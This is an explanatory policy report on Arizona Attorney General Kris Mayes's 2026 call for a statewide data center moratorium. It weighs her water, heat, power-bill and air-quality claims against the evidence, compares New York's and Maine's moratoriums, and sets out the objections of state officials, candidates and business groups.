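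Project Blue is an example of Mayes's upper range. Its original design would have used about 870 acre-feet (283 million gallons) of water a year across as many as ten buildings, Government Technology reported. That is roughly what two golf courses in Pima County use. After the Tucson City Council rejected the project, the developer committed to a zero-water cooling system, according to Grist, a climate news site. Mayes's range is accurate for evaporative cooling but a poor guide to what developers in Arizona now say they will build.

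### Where the 450 percent comes from

Mayes also cited a 2025 estimate that water demand related to data centers could rise by more than 450 percent if developers built everything planned around Phoenix. The numbers match those in *Drained by Data*, a September 2025 report by Ceres, a nonprofit that advises investors on sustainability. Ceres counted 124 built or planned data centers in the area and looked six years ahead.

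Phoenix New Times' *Phoenix data center water use could jump 900% in 6 years* reported separate estimates for cooling and for power plants. Cooling water would rise from 385 million gallons a year to 3.7 billion. The water that power plants use to supply the data centers would rise from 2.9 billion gallons to 14.5 billion. Combined annual use would rise from 10,078 acre-feet to nearly 56,000, or about 455 percent, with power plants accounting for more than three-quarters of the increase. Mayes's phrase "data center-related water demand" can include this water, but few readers would guess that power plants use most of the total.

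The projection assumes that every planned project goes ahead, which seems unlikely because many of the developers in line for power or tax breaks have no tenant. Sarah Porter of the Kyl Center for Water Policy told Phoenix New Times that Arizona power plants already use less water per unit of electricity than they once did, and will use much less as utilities add renewable energy. She said Ceres did not explain why it left this out. Ceres replied that its report acknowledges such improvements and that one company's savings may not be enough if many others draw on the same water source.

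Porter also caught an error that exaggerates data centers' water use relative to a city's. Ceres used national household averages to estimate that Scottsdale uses about 7.2 billion gallons a year, but the city delivers 32.5 billion.

Ceres's baseline is also uncertain, but it may be too low rather than too high. Amber Walsh of Bluefield Research, a water market research firm, told The Arizona Republic that local suppliers delivered an estimated 10,200 acre-feet or so to Arizona's data centers in 2025. Ceres's total is 10,078 acre-feet, but most of that is water used by power plants. If Walsh's figure covers only water delivered to the data centers, as it appears to, it is nearly nine times Ceres's estimate for cooling. Walsh's figure covers all of Arizona and Ceres's covers only greater Phoenix, but that probably explains only a little of the gap. Companies could settle the question by publishing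 each site's water use, but none of the several that Grist asked would do so.

The table converts these amounts into acre-feet and compares them with farming around Phoenix, which Porter said uses about 580,000 acre-feet a year.

| Water used in a year | Acre-feet | Homes it could supply | Relative to Phoenix-area farm use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million gallons | 31 | about 90 | 0.005% |
| 100 million gallons | 307 | about 920 | 0.05% |
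| 500 million gallons | 1,530 | about 4,600 | 0.3% |
| Ceres's projection, cooling only | 11,400 | about 34,000 | 2% |
| Ceres's projection, with power plants | 55,900 | about 168,000 | 10% |

Grist calculated that even the water Ceres projects for cooling would equal about 1 percent of what Phoenix-area homes use, and less than half a percent of the region's total. That total is uncertain. Grist also says farms use about 35 percent of the region's water, and if that share is the 580,000 acre-feet Porter gave, cooling would use about 0.7 percent of the total. Including the power plants' water raises the share to between 2 and 3.5 percent, although some of that water would come from outside the region.

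If developers built every data center Ceres counted, the centers and the power plants supplying them would use about 46,000 more acre-feet of water a year, equal to 6 percent of the river water Arizona loses under the new rules. A moratorium could help keep a bad shortage from getting slightly worse, but it could not make up for the cut.

### The industry's reply

*Data Centers and Water Use*, a fact sheet from the Data Center Coalition, cites a February 2026 report by Porter's center as finding that Arizona's data centers use less water than its golf courses, beverage plants, semiconductor factories, sand and gravel mines or power plants. The last comparison is a little misleading because power plants use some of their water to generate electricity for data centers. The coalition also says its members are reducing their water use with air cooling and closed loops. Jen Springman of the Goldwater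 Institute, a free-market think tank in Phoenix, said most new data centers "use very minimal water" (quoted in Schmidt, 2026, *Pima County Considers Temporary Ban on Data Centers*).

Some outside reporting supports this. Grist reported that industrial water use around Phoenix had stayed level for several years while data centers multiplied. In Mesa, where Apple and Meta both have clusters of data centers, industry used only about 6 percent of the city's drinking-quality water in 2024. Microsoft told Grist that its water-cooled data centers in Arizona are net consumers of water only when the temperature is above 85 degrees Fahrenheit, and that it will build only zero-water data centers in the state from now on.

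The regional trend is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Green Living Magazine's *AI’s Hidden Thirst*, which describes the Kyl Center report, says municipal systems serve most data centers in central Arizona. If the state records that water as municipal use, growth in that use would not show up in the industrial figures.

Supporters also argue that a data center can replace something that uses more water. Water Agenda, an Arizona newsletter, put data centers at 0.5 percent of the state's water use and said the technology sector as a whole uses very little compared with farming. A low-water data center on a formerly irrigated field almost certainly reduces the water used on that land. Even Project Blue's original design would have used about 3 acre-feet per acre of its 290-acre site. The average golf course in the state's groundwater management areas used 4.1 acre-feet per acre in 2023,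 according to the Water Resources Research Center (2026) at the University of Arizona. But building on untouched desert saves no water, and the saving on farmland lasts only if nobody else takes the water.

In Buckeye, the developer Tract took over a stalled housing project for a $20 billion data center complex, which the city's mayor told Grist would use less water than the homes would have. Grist puts the number of homes at around 2,000, but The Water Desk's *Data centers a small, but growing factor in Arizona’s water budget* says more than 9,700. If an acre-foot supplies three homes for a year, the homes would have used about 670 acre-feet a year by the first count and about 3,200 by the second. Nobody had built the homes, however, and the state has blocked Buckeye from permitting new development that relies on groundwater. The complex may use less water than the homes would have, but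 it still uses more than the land did before. Tract has promised to help buy other supplies to make up for the groundwater it pumps.

Porter worries that water promised to a data center won't be available for later projects, such as a craft-beer factory. State rules keep cities around Phoenix from taking on more development than they can supply with water for a century. Her concern supports Mayes's request for a plan better than the 450 percent figure does, because it applies even if each data center uses a modest amount of water.

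### La Paz County's groundwater

Mayes tied her request to groundwater in La Paz County, a rural county on the state's western border where cities short of river water might look for more. She said in her statement that Wall Street firms were trying to ship the groundwater to Phoenix "to fuel the Valley's growth" and that the county's residents and leaders opposed it. State law generally forbids moving groundwater from rural basins to the big cities, but makes exceptions for a few basins in western Arizona.

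The statement does not name the firms, the amount of water they want to move or any data center that would use it. The Phoenix area is also adding houses, factories and shops, which would need the water even if data center approvals stopped. So the dispute is mainly about whether investors should be able to move rural groundwater to cities, which a moratorium would not decide.

Phoenix, Mesa and Avondale cap how much city water a large industrial user may have, and make it buy additional supplies if it wants more. Grist reported that large users had brought Mesa about 7,800 acre-feet this way, though the city would not name the companies. These rules protect city residents, but they also lead companies to look for water to buy. Some of it could come from rural areas, where households with wells already compete with large alfalfa and dairy farms for water from shrinking aquifers.

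### Trading water for electricity

Dry cooling, which uses air instead of evaporating water, avoids most on-site water use but needs more electricity. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a paper on data centers and public water systems, reports that evaporative cooling at one large technology company's new Louisiana campuses reduces electricity demand at the summer peak by 25 to 35 percent compared with dry cooling. This means dry cooling there needs about a third to a half more power on the hottest days. The figure for Arizona could differ because its air is hotter and drier.

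Arizona's grid has the least spare capacity during those hours. The Arizona Republic used air quality records to estimate that planned data centers in Maricopa County would need at least 8.5 gigawatts, as much as the highest demand APS has recorded across its whole territory. The river shortage also reduces supply. Quartz (2026) reported in May that lower water releases could cut hydropower at Hoover Dam by up to 40 percent as early as the fall.

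Power plants may also consume some of the water that data centers save. The Water Resources Research Center says steam plants with cooling towers consume an average of 2.1 liters per kilowatt-hour, while dry-cooled plants use only traces. A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year. If all of that came from plants with cooling towers, they would consume about 1,500 acre-feet of water a year, well above the 870 that Project Blue once planned to use on site.

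Switching to air cooling adds only part of that, because the servers need most of the electricity either way. The switch probably saves water overall in most cases. But "zero-water" describes only the data center's own cooling system, and the power plant may be somewhere with less water to spare. A later Ceres study of seven states, from August 2026, found that about two-thirds of the power plants it evaluated were in areas with medium-high to extremely high water stress. Latitude Media singled out those in Arizona and Illinois.

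### The four-degree study

Air cooling also releases heat outdoors. Mayes said data centers can raise nearby temperatures by as much as four degrees Fahrenheit, a figure from David Sailor and two colleagues at Arizona State University. Their study, published in May 2026, was the first to measure air temperatures directly upwind and downwind of data centers. Between June 18 and October 25, 2025, they drove cars with fast-response sensors around four Phoenix-area sites and through nearby neighborhoods. ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) explains that several cars went out at once so that the team could compare upwind and downwind temperatures at the same moment. The sites ranged from a single 36 MW building in Mesa to a 169 MW campus in Chandler.

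The cooling equipment blew out air 14 to 25 degrees hotter than its surroundings. Air downwind averaged 1.3 to 1.6 degrees warmer than air upwind, and the largest difference was four degrees. The researchers could detect the effect up to a third of a mile from a site's perimeter. Construction Dive confused these findings when it reported warming of 1.3 to 4 degrees "a third of a mile away", which was the farthest distance at which the researchers could detect any warming.

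Mayes accurately reported the figure as a maximum, but a typical neighbor downwind would experience well under half that warming. She also agrees with Sailor that even one degree can increase air conditioning use and power bills, though the study measured temperatures, not bills.

Four sites in one warm season is a small sample, and a difference between two places can also reflect pavement, trees or traffic. Sailor expects to find larger effects as the team measures in more kinds of weather. Despite these limits, the measurements are much better evidence than a more dramatic study that Fortune (2026) covered. A team led from the University of Cambridge used satellite data on more than 6,000 data centers and found average warming of 3.6 degrees, with effects up to 6.2 miles away. But the satellites measured the temperature of the land surface rather than the air temperature that people feel.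 The surface temperature can rise when a roof and a parking lot replace a field, even if the building is empty.

If the warming fades within five blocks, a city can do a lot to protect residents by keeping data centers away from homes, or by requiring the greenbelts and redesigned cooling equipment that the researchers suggested. A statewide halt would prevent new hot spots while it lasted, but it would not help people who already live beside one. The researchers think the combined effect of several data centers close together could be substantial.

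### Diesel exhaust and ozone in Pima County

Mayes mentioned on-site power generation near homes as a source of local opposition, but made no claim about its effect on the air. Pima County had released a 20-page report on the health effects of data centers the week before. According to Ferguson's *A golden goose and a gold rush* (2026), the county had partnered with the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health a year earlier, during the uproar over Project Blue. The report came too late for some decisions. In December 2025 the county's supervisors had voted 3 to 2 against an earlier health review, according to an opinion piece in the Arizona Daily Star. The county administrator doubted that staff could finish one before the developer's Christmas Day deadline.

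The report's main concern about air is backup generators. Data centers cannot lose power, so many install dozens of large diesel generators and test them regularly, as the American Lung Association (2026) described. The exhaust contains nitrogen oxides. In sunlight and heat, both plentiful in a Tucson summer, these react with fumes called volatile organic compounds to form ozone, which irritates the lungs.

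Pima County has almost no room for more ozone. Its monitors averaged 0.070 parts per million from 2020 to 2022, according to the Pima Association of Governments' *Air Quality Status in Pima County*. That equals the federal limit, which a county violates only by exceeding it. Ferguson noted that one of the monitors with the highest readings is just down the street from Project Blue, a detail missing from the county's report.

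Cars and trucks are a main source of the pollutants that form ozone in the county, and critics of the report's argument blame the high readings on traffic on nearby Interstate 10. Backup generators run mostly during tests and blackouts, so their total emissions may be small compared with those from traffic. A gas plant that powers a data center around the clock would emit more. But the county is so close to the limit that it could exceed it without a large new source, and it cannot regulate emissions from vehicles passing through.

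If Pima County exceeded the ozone limit, the federal government could declare it out of compliance, and local businesses would bear much of the cost of reducing pollution. Maricopa County is already out of compliance. Its ozone is still too high even though it inspects businesses regularly and lets them trade credits for cutting emissions.

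## What Mayes asked for on August 31, 2026

Mayes called for "a statewide pause on the approval and construction of new data centers", especially hyperscale sites for AI. In the statement from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, she asked lawmakers and Governor Hobbs to enact a law halting approvals until Arizona had a plan to manage the industry's growth. She was the first statewide elected official in Arizona to ask for a moratorium, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *To build or not to build?* (2026).

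The legislature could not act on the request quickly because it was not due back until January 2027, and Republicans still controlled both houses. MacDonald-Evoy (2026), in *Kris Mayes calls for no new AI data centers*, expected a moratorium to be hard to pass because House Republican leaders had spent the past few years pushing bills to help data centers get power. Hobbs did not endorse the request. Her spokesman, Christian Slater, repeated her existing goals on the tax break, water charges and utility bills.

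Her main reasons were electricity bills and strain on the grid, water use during the Colorado River shortage, and the heat from air-cooled sites.

She also objected to how decisions are made. She said opposition was especially intense where nobody had properly consulted the community and where developers were building power plants in or near residential neighborhoods. This complaint doesn't depend on the disputed figures for bills and water, because developers could still fail to consult residents about a data center that paid all its costs and used no water.

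The complaint has some support inside state government. A report from the Governor's Office of Resiliency found that communities were "overwhelmed" by the number and size of the proposals, according to Arizona Capitol Times. Cynthia Zwick, who directs the Residential Utility Consumer Office, blamed the backlash on developers, utilities and elected officials who had not shared the facts openly. A pause would give residents more time but would not by itself give them a hearing on the next project.

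### What the request left open

Mayes did not say how long the pause would last, what size of project it would cover, what would happen to approved or half-built projects, or what would count as a plan, all of which a bill would have to settle.

It is unclear whether the moratorium would stop construction or only approvals. Mayes mentioned construction once, in the opening sentence of the statement. Her request to lawmakers and her quoted remarks refer only to approvals. A halt on approvals alone would let developers that already have permits keep building.

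News outlets reported the details differently. MacDonald-Evoy described a pause specifically for data centers that power AI, but Mayes had said "particularly", which does not exclude other data centers. The Copper Courier's *AG Mayes calls for data center halt* describes a freeze until "resource protections are in place", which could take much longer than writing a plan.

Somebody would have to write that plan, and somebody would have to decide that it was good enough to end the pause. Mayes named neither. Without a deadline, opponents of data centers could prolong the pause by never agreeing to a plan, and supporters could end it early with a weak one. A fixed end date avoids both problems but may arrive before the plan does. (A separate proposal in Pima County would last four months.)

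The size threshold would also affect which data centers a moratorium covers. A 50 MW threshold would cover Project Blue, at 286 MW, but not the 36 MW building in Mesa from the Arizona State University heat study. A 20 MW threshold would cover both.

Lawmakers would also have to define what counts as a single data center. A bill that borrowed the definition in Arizona's tax law might let a developer divide a large campus into buildings that each fall below the limit. A bill the New York legislature passed in June avoids this by combining facilities on the same site that have a common owner, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

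Mayes made her request four months before lawmakers could take it up, which gave developers time to seek approvals first. In June, companies had rushed to apply for the tax break before it closed. Rezoning land takes far more work than applying for a tax exemption, so a rush for approvals would probably be smaller. Lawmakers could discourage such a rush by setting a cutoff date before the law takes effect.

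### Project Eagle in Glendale

These details matter for Project Eagle, a proposal in Glendale, a suburb northwest of Phoenix. The project, formerly called Project Baccara, would have three data centers of about 330,000 square feet each and its own power plant. On August 25, six days before Mayes's announcement, the city council held a workshop on annexing the site, according to ABC15's *Arizona AG calls for statewide pause on new data centers*.

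The county had already given the developer permission to build. Council member Lauren Tolmachoff said this made the project an existing property right, and that it was "going to get built" whether or not Glendale annexed the land. Council member Lupe Conchas opposed it but acknowledged "a big fiscal impact of 14.4 million". The council had not voted on annexation when ABC15 reported on the project.

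Project Eagle already has the county's permission, so a state pause that covered only new zoning approvals probably wouldn't stop it, although ABC15 suggested that a pause could. If annexation required a new city approval for the data centers, such a pause might block that approval and leave the developer free to build under the county's rules. Glendale would then have less control over the project and might lose the revenue Conchas mentioned.

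A pause that also covered building and power plant permits could stop the project if the developer still needed any of them. A halt on construction would stop it no matter which permits the developer had, but would also give the owner the strongest reason to seek compensation under Proposition 207.

April Butler, who lives near the site, told ABC15 that Mayes's announcement brought "a lot of relief". She was worried about water, heat, possible chemical contamination and the project's distance from Luke Air Force Base. She also felt officials had "basically told" residents the project would go ahead. Her account fits Mayes's complaint about consultation, but a pause on future approvals would do little about the permission the county has already granted.

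### A "gold rush" in the desert

On the day of her announcement, Mayes told the Tucson Agenda, a local newsletter, that most Arizonans were worried about a "data center gold rush" and its effect on the state's long-term health and prosperity. President Trump was meanwhile promoting data centers as a "golden goose". Ferguson reported that Mayes wanted the pause to give Hobbs and the legislature time to agree on a single set of rules for the whole state.

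That goal is more specific than the "plan" in her press release, but it leaves open whether state rules would set a minimum that cities and counties could exceed or replace local rules altogether. With a minimum, Chandler could still refuse a data center, as it did in December 2025. If state rules replaced local ones, a developer that met them might be able to build there anyway.

Mayes also told the newsletter that there was a place for data centers, "but it's not in a desert" already facing a possible water crisis. Taken literally, that is an argument for a permanent ban in much of Arizona, including Phoenix and Tucson. She sounded more open at the Cochise town hall on December 3, where she told a supporter of SpaceX's Colossus 3 project, "I'm not flatly opposed to data centers."

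The two remarks are consistent if she would rather see data centers go elsewhere but would accept some on strict terms. Her other comments that day support this reading, since they dealt with terms for a project that might go ahead. In a radio interview before the town hall, she said residents could ask SpaceX to pay for local needs such as more state troopers or higher teacher pay, De Leon reported. She also asked whether the company would buy out homeowners near the site. But the change in tone matters for the bill, because a plan to set conditions would look very different from one to keep data centers out of the desert.

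### How New York and Maine designed theirs

New York and Maine had both attempted a statewide halt before Mayes made her request. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed one by executive order on July 14, 2026. Maine's legislature passed a bill in April, but Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed it.

| | Mayes's request | New York's order | Maine's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size covered | Not stated, but "particularly" hyperscale AI sites | 50 MW or more | 20 MW or more |
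| What stops | Approvals, and possibly construction | Certain state environmental permits | New state and local applications to build or operate |
| When it ends | When Arizona has a plan | When the state completes an environmental review | November 1, 2027 |
| Projects in progress | Not stated | Proceed if the state had already accepted their applications as complete | No exemption for a contested project in the town of Jay |
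| Status | No law yet | In force in late October 2026 | Vetoed on April 24, 2026 |

Hochul's moratorium order covers only discretionary permits from New York's Department of Environmental Conservation, which officials can refuse on their own judgment. These can include permits for wetlands, air pollution and stormwater, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026). The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It also does not affect local permits, so a large data center that needs no discretionary permit from the department can still go ahead.

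New York's pause is open-ended too, because the order sets no deadline for the environmental review. News reports often gave it a one-year limit. Sataua (2026), in *‘New York will lead the way’*, wrote that the order halted any new development until July 2027, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* gave the limit as "up to one year". One year is Hochul's estimate of how long the review will take, as Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explained.

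In New York, the Department of Public Service must complete a review covering energy, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. It must also hold a technical conference by December 31, 2026, and publish a proposal for connecting very large customers to the grid by February 12, 2027. Another agency had 60 days to write guidance for towns negotiating with developers. It suggested that a town should receive $1 million in benefits for each megawatt of demand, according to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*. Mayes could answer one of the biggest open questions about her request by naming an agency and a document, as New York did.

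Copying the rest of the order would do less in Arizona, where cities and counties make many of the key decisions. It would not affect Project Eagle's county entitlements or its annexation by Glendale. The project would have to wait only if it still needed a state permit of the kind the order covers. A law can bind local governments as well as state agencies, which is a good reason for Mayes to have asked for one.

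Some of the industry finds New York's approach tolerable. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, preferred the order to the bill the legislature had passed a month earlier. The bill would set the threshold at 20 MW, create separate electric and water rates for data centers, and require them to produce their own energy, some of it renewable. Hochul's staff called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act. By late October, Hochul had not taken a position on the bill, and she had until the end of the year to sign or veto it.

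Hochul had also changed her mind. In May she said she was not talking about "a flat-out moratorium", but two months later she ordered a pause, and she then made it central to her re-election campaign. Hobbs said in July that nobody was discussing a moratorium for Arizona. She could change her mind too, but she faced less pressure in the summer of 2026 because Arizona's Republican legislature had not passed a stricter bill, as New York's had before Hochul acted.

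Maine's bill would have been much closer to a full halt. It had a fixed end date and would have barred state and local agencies from accepting applications for new data centers of 20 MW or more. It would also have created a council to study the industry. Mills said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million project at a former paper mill in Jay.

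That project's position was similar to Project Eagle's. It was under contract and had several permits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026). Mills expected it to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones to a town that had lost its mill. The bill's sponsor, Representative Melanie Sachs, replied that protecting one project put ratepayers and the grid statewide at risk. Nearly all Democratic legislators had backed the bill, but its supporters were well short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*.

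Maine had only nine data centers at the time. Arizona has far more projects in progress, so its lawmakers are likely to face many more requests for exemptions. Each exemption would make the bill easier to pass but would also allow more projects to go ahead.

### Other states

No other state appears to have adopted a halt by late October 2026. Campbell cited a National Conference of State Legislatures count of at least 15 states besides New York that were considering a ban or moratorium. Maryland Governor Wes Moore proposed regulations in September but no pause (Willis and Wintrode, 2026, *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*).

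By early August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction, while governors and state lawmakers hesitated to follow New York, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). New Mexico may take up the question at about the same time as Arizona, since lawmakers there plan to introduce a moratorium bill in their 2027 session, according to *State lawmakers plan data center moratorium bill for 2027 legislative session* (Davis, 2026).

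## Who objected in September 2026, and why

Mayes's call for a moratorium drew opposition from both parties within days. The state chamber of commerce mocked it on September 1, and Governor Hobbs, a fellow Democrat, rejected it on September 3. The Republican ticket for governor also rejected it. Most of these critics agreed, though, that data centers should pay their own costs, and both candidates for governor wanted to end the industry's tax break. They mainly disagreed with Mayes about whether approvals should stop while the state worked out its rules.

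### The Arizona Offline Pledge

In *Arizona Chamber introduces 'Arizona Offline Pledge' amid calls for data center moratorium* (2026), the Arizona Chamber of Commerce & Industry invited supporters of a moratorium to give up social media, AI, streaming, online banking, digital payments, cloud storage, GPS navigation, video calls and telehealth. Courtney Coolidge, the chamber's executive vice president, said that anyone willing to call for a moratorium on data centers should be willing to give up "all the modern conveniences they make possible".

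Mayes wanted the state to stop approving new data centers. Existing ones would keep running, so a moratorium would not interrupt anyone's online banking. Banks also don't need to keep their servers in Arizona to serve customers there.

The pledge works better as a complaint about fairness. If Arizonans keep using more of these services but refuse new data centers, people in other states will have to live beside them. By the Corporation Commission's April count, halting every planned project would hold back about five times the state's current capacity. But Arizona already hosts more data centers than most states, and many of the planned ones have no tenant and may never open. A one-year pause would delay some of that capacity, while a halt that lasted until lawmakers agreed on a plan could block much of it.

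Coolidge also accepted that communities had legitimate concerns, and the chamber wanted the state to discuss where data centers should go and what responsible growth looks like. The chamber pointed to water-saving technology, and to policies that make large users pay for the infrastructure they need, as signs that Arizona was already dealing with the problem. Rules like these, unlike a blanket halt, can separate good projects from bad ones.

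She overstated her case in saying that Arizona "has never responded to difficult growth challenges by simply stopping". The state has blocked Buckeye from permitting new development that relies on groundwater. But builders there can still go ahead if they find another water supply, so the restriction is closer to the chamber's approach than to a blanket halt. Lawmakers could write a data center moratorium the same way, letting individual projects proceed before it ends if they meet set conditions.

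Whether the state needs a pause while it writes rules depends on the rule. The Commission can usually change what a data center pays for power after it opens, so a late cost rule can still achieve much of its purpose. (Project Blue may be an exception, since its contract lets rates change only if both companies agree.) A late siting rule is much less useful because the data center will already be built. The chamber's argument against a pause is therefore stronger on electricity bills than on heat or distance from homes.

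Some business leaders had also resisted milder measures. A coalition of 65 business leaders wrote to Hobbs with concerns about the state's plans to withdraw the industry's incentives, according to Edelen in *Business coalition challenges Hobbs on data center policy changes*. They also asked for more openness about data centers' energy costs and economic contribution. Mayes's office wants much the same information about Project Blue.

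### Hobbs's alternative

"I don't think a statewide moratorium is the answer," Gov. Hobbs said at a press conference on September 3, according to *Gov. Hobbs won't pause Arizona data center development* (2026). She said data centers made sense in some places and were an important part of the state's high-tech economy, but had to pay for themselves without raising Arizonans' utility costs.

She had held this position for months. In December 2025, the week after Chandler rejected its data center, she declined to call for a statewide mandate because some growing cities wanted the property tax revenue, ABC15 reported. A month later she proposed ending the tax exemption and charging for water, and said, "We're not telling cities what they can or can't do" (Priest 2026, *Legislature sees bipartisan support for new data center regulation*).

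Charging data centers their full cost, as she proposes, would stop those worth building only because they avoid sales tax or because other customers pay for their power lines. Projects that can afford the full cost would go ahead, and officials would not have to choose among them. The state would also avoid most of the legal risk of telling landowners they cannot build.

But Hobbs has little control over what data centers pay. The Corporation Commission or a utility's own board sets electricity rates, and permanently repealing the tax exemption would probably require a two-thirds vote of the legislature. KJZZ (2026) reported that hundreds of developments could still benefit from the exemption in the years ahead, even with the tax-break pause.

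The legislature would decide on the water fee, but a penny a gallon is small next to the cost of a data center. KAWC (2025) reported a high estimate of 622 million gallons a year for Project Blue's original water demand at full build-out. The fee on that would be about $6.2 million a year, for a project that costs $3.6 billion. A closed-loop site that used 10 million gallons would owe $100,000. The fee could pay for conservation, as Hobbs intended, but it would rarely change a company's decision about whether to build.

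Prices also don't stop a data center from being built in the wrong place. Maren Mahoney, who directs the governor's resiliency office, told Axios in June that the three-year pause on tax breaks "gives us a little breathing room". The pause gives the state time to rethink its incentives, but companies can keep applying and building, so a town with several pending applications gets no extra time.

### Biggs, Kerr and local choice

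Andy Biggs, the Republican candidate for governor, held similar views to Hobbs on taxes. At a June primary debate, he endorsed the tax-break pause so warmly that Phoenix New Times said he seemed to be recording a campaign ad for her. By September he had committed to repealing the exemption, according to Arizona Capitol Times.

His running mate, former state senator Sine Kerr, told the radio station KTAR that the ticket would not support an outright moratorium and would rather leave decisions to local communities. She said that with responsible guidelines, "there is a place for data centers."

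Chandler turned down a data center, while Buckeye is looking for more. A statewide halt would overrule Buckeye to protect towns that can already say no. In a national survey of 2,533 registered voters from August 12 to 16, 68 percent said communities should be able to limit data centers that strain local resources, and 22 percent said they should accept the strain for the sake of growth, according to The Center Square. That result supports a town's right to refuse, but it is little evidence on whether a state should stop approvals everywhere.

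Kerr's position assumes that a community's decision will be final, but sometimes it isn't. After Tucson refused to annex Project Blue, the developer continued the project outside the city limits.

Residents who dislike a council's approval of a data center can try to overturn it by referendum, as opponents in Marana planned to do. In April the Republican-controlled legislature passed HB 2873, which would have weakened that power by allowing a referendum petition to be withdrawn before the vote. A developer might then have been able to make a deal with a petition's organizers, and the other signers would have lost their chance to vote. CALÓ News (2026) reported that a lobbyist for a data center developer pushed the bill and that Hobbs vetoed it. Biggs, a member of Congress, had no vote on the bill, but a governor who wanted to leave data centers to local communities would also need to protect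 the referendum.

### Petersen and the candidates for the Corporation Commission

Mayes's opponent in the attorney general's race was Warren Petersen, the president of the state Senate. Fischer (2026), in *Mayes, Petersen clash over Trump, ICE in attorney general’s debate*, reported that the two clashed over data centers at their debate on September 23. Beck (2026), in *How should Arizona handle data centers*, called data centers another issue that "deeply divides" the candidates.

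An objection based on property rights would fit Petersen's record. As a legislator, he worked on a measure requiring cities and counties to consider property rights when they change zoning, according to Kunichoff's *Arizona attorney general voter guide* (2026). A company that buys land zoned for a data center pays for the right to build one, and a moratorium suspends that right. But the neighbors own property too, and a data center that makes their street hotter or noisier makes their homes less pleasant to live in. Halting only new rezonings would take less from landowners, because those seeking rezoning don't yet have permission to build a data center.

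Two of the Corporation Commission's five seats were also on the November ballot. Kevin Thompson, the Republican incumbent, said at the Commission's April workshop that it was not realistic to "simply say no to new data centers". In a statement from the Arizona Corporation Commission (2025), he said large users should instead bear the cost of new power plants and infrastructure that "solely benefits a particular business or industry".

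That standard doesn't determine how to divide the cost of a power plant that serves everyone, the subject of most of the argument over bills. Thompson had also drawn criticism because his firm, Broadmore Consulting, represented a data center client. That is a good reason to want published figures on what it costs to serve data centers, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

The other Republican candidate, state representative Ralph Heap, told Arizona Capitol Times in May that he would support data center growth to help the country dominate AI. National capacity could matter a great deal, but that is a reason to build data centers somewhere in the United States, not necessarily in Arizona.

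The Democrats running for the Commission, Clara Pratte and Jonathon Hill, did not join Mayes's call either, though their goals were close to hers. They promised "strict rules" to stop data centers from draining the state's water and pushing their energy costs onto other customers. The Commission could not have imposed a moratorium by itself, although it can make power harder for data centers to get by rejecting a contract.

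### Investment, taxes and jobs

The Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to data center restrictions shortly before Mayes called for a statewide moratorium. In August, its coalitions manager, Jen Springman, told Schmidt that a moratorium signals that an area is "closed for business". She also said that retroactive zoning rules do not remove demand, and that they shift investment elsewhere and raise long-term costs for consumers. She was discussing local restrictions, such as the four-month moratorium that Pima County had told its staff to draft, but her argument applies at least as well to a statewide one.

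A lot of investment is at stake. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to put more than $700 billion into American data centers. During a pause, a company with a deadline could move its project to another state for good. Waiting would do less harm to landowners who have no tenant, like many of those who rushed to apply for the tax break in June.

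If Springman is right that investment would move to other states, two of the other objections get weaker. Arizonans could keep their cloud services, because the servers would run in Texas or Ohio, and the country would keep most of the AI capacity that Heap wants. If the projects could not move, those objections would be stronger, but Arizona would have less reason to fear losing the investment permanently. A critic can worry about both outcomes, because some projects could move more easily than others, but no single project could both move to another state and be lost to the country.

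Springman also said data centers bring "huge amounts of tax revenue". She cited Richland Parish, Louisiana, where sales tax revenue jumped after Meta began building a large data center, and some teachers received one-time $50,000 bonuses. Arizona has given up much of that kind of revenue since 2013 by exempting certified data centers.

Her argument is stronger than it was a year earlier because the tax break is paused. A new data center without a certificate now pays sales tax on its servers, so a moratorium could cost Arizona more revenue than it would have before July 2026, though some of that revenue would only be delayed if the project waited. Sundareshan, a lawmaker who tried to repeal the exemption, told Deseret News (2026) that repeal would restore a "free market" baseline.

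Labor's interest is more immediate because electricians and pipefitters cannot easily wait a year for a postponed job, even if the developer can. A halt on approvals would reduce their future work, and a halt on construction could end jobs they already have. In September 2025, a year before Mayes's request, KAWC quoted a union representative named Holly, who said Arizona's role in building new technology meant "thousands of quality union jobs for our members".

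Most of the jobs a data center creates end when the building is finished. For the project in Jay, Maine, Governor Mills expected roughly eight construction jobs for every permanent one. A pause that spared projects already under construction would do the least harm to construction workers, but it would not help residents near those sites.

### Trump's post of August 31

President Trump defended data centers in a Truth Social post aimed at the whole country on the same day that Mayes called for her moratorium. He wrote that communities should turn data centers away only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor". He promised jobs and far lower taxes to communities that accepted the centers, and warned that if the country killed the "Golden Goose", people would have only themselves to blame. Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) described the post as a political risk nine weeks before the midterm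 elections, on an issue that other Republicans were trying to escape.

Trump had given fuller reasons earlier in the month, calling both the jobs and the taxes paid "enormous" (Fortune's *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers* (2026)). In an interview that aired on August 23, he said data centers were not taking power from the grid because "they're making their own power plants" (Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026)).

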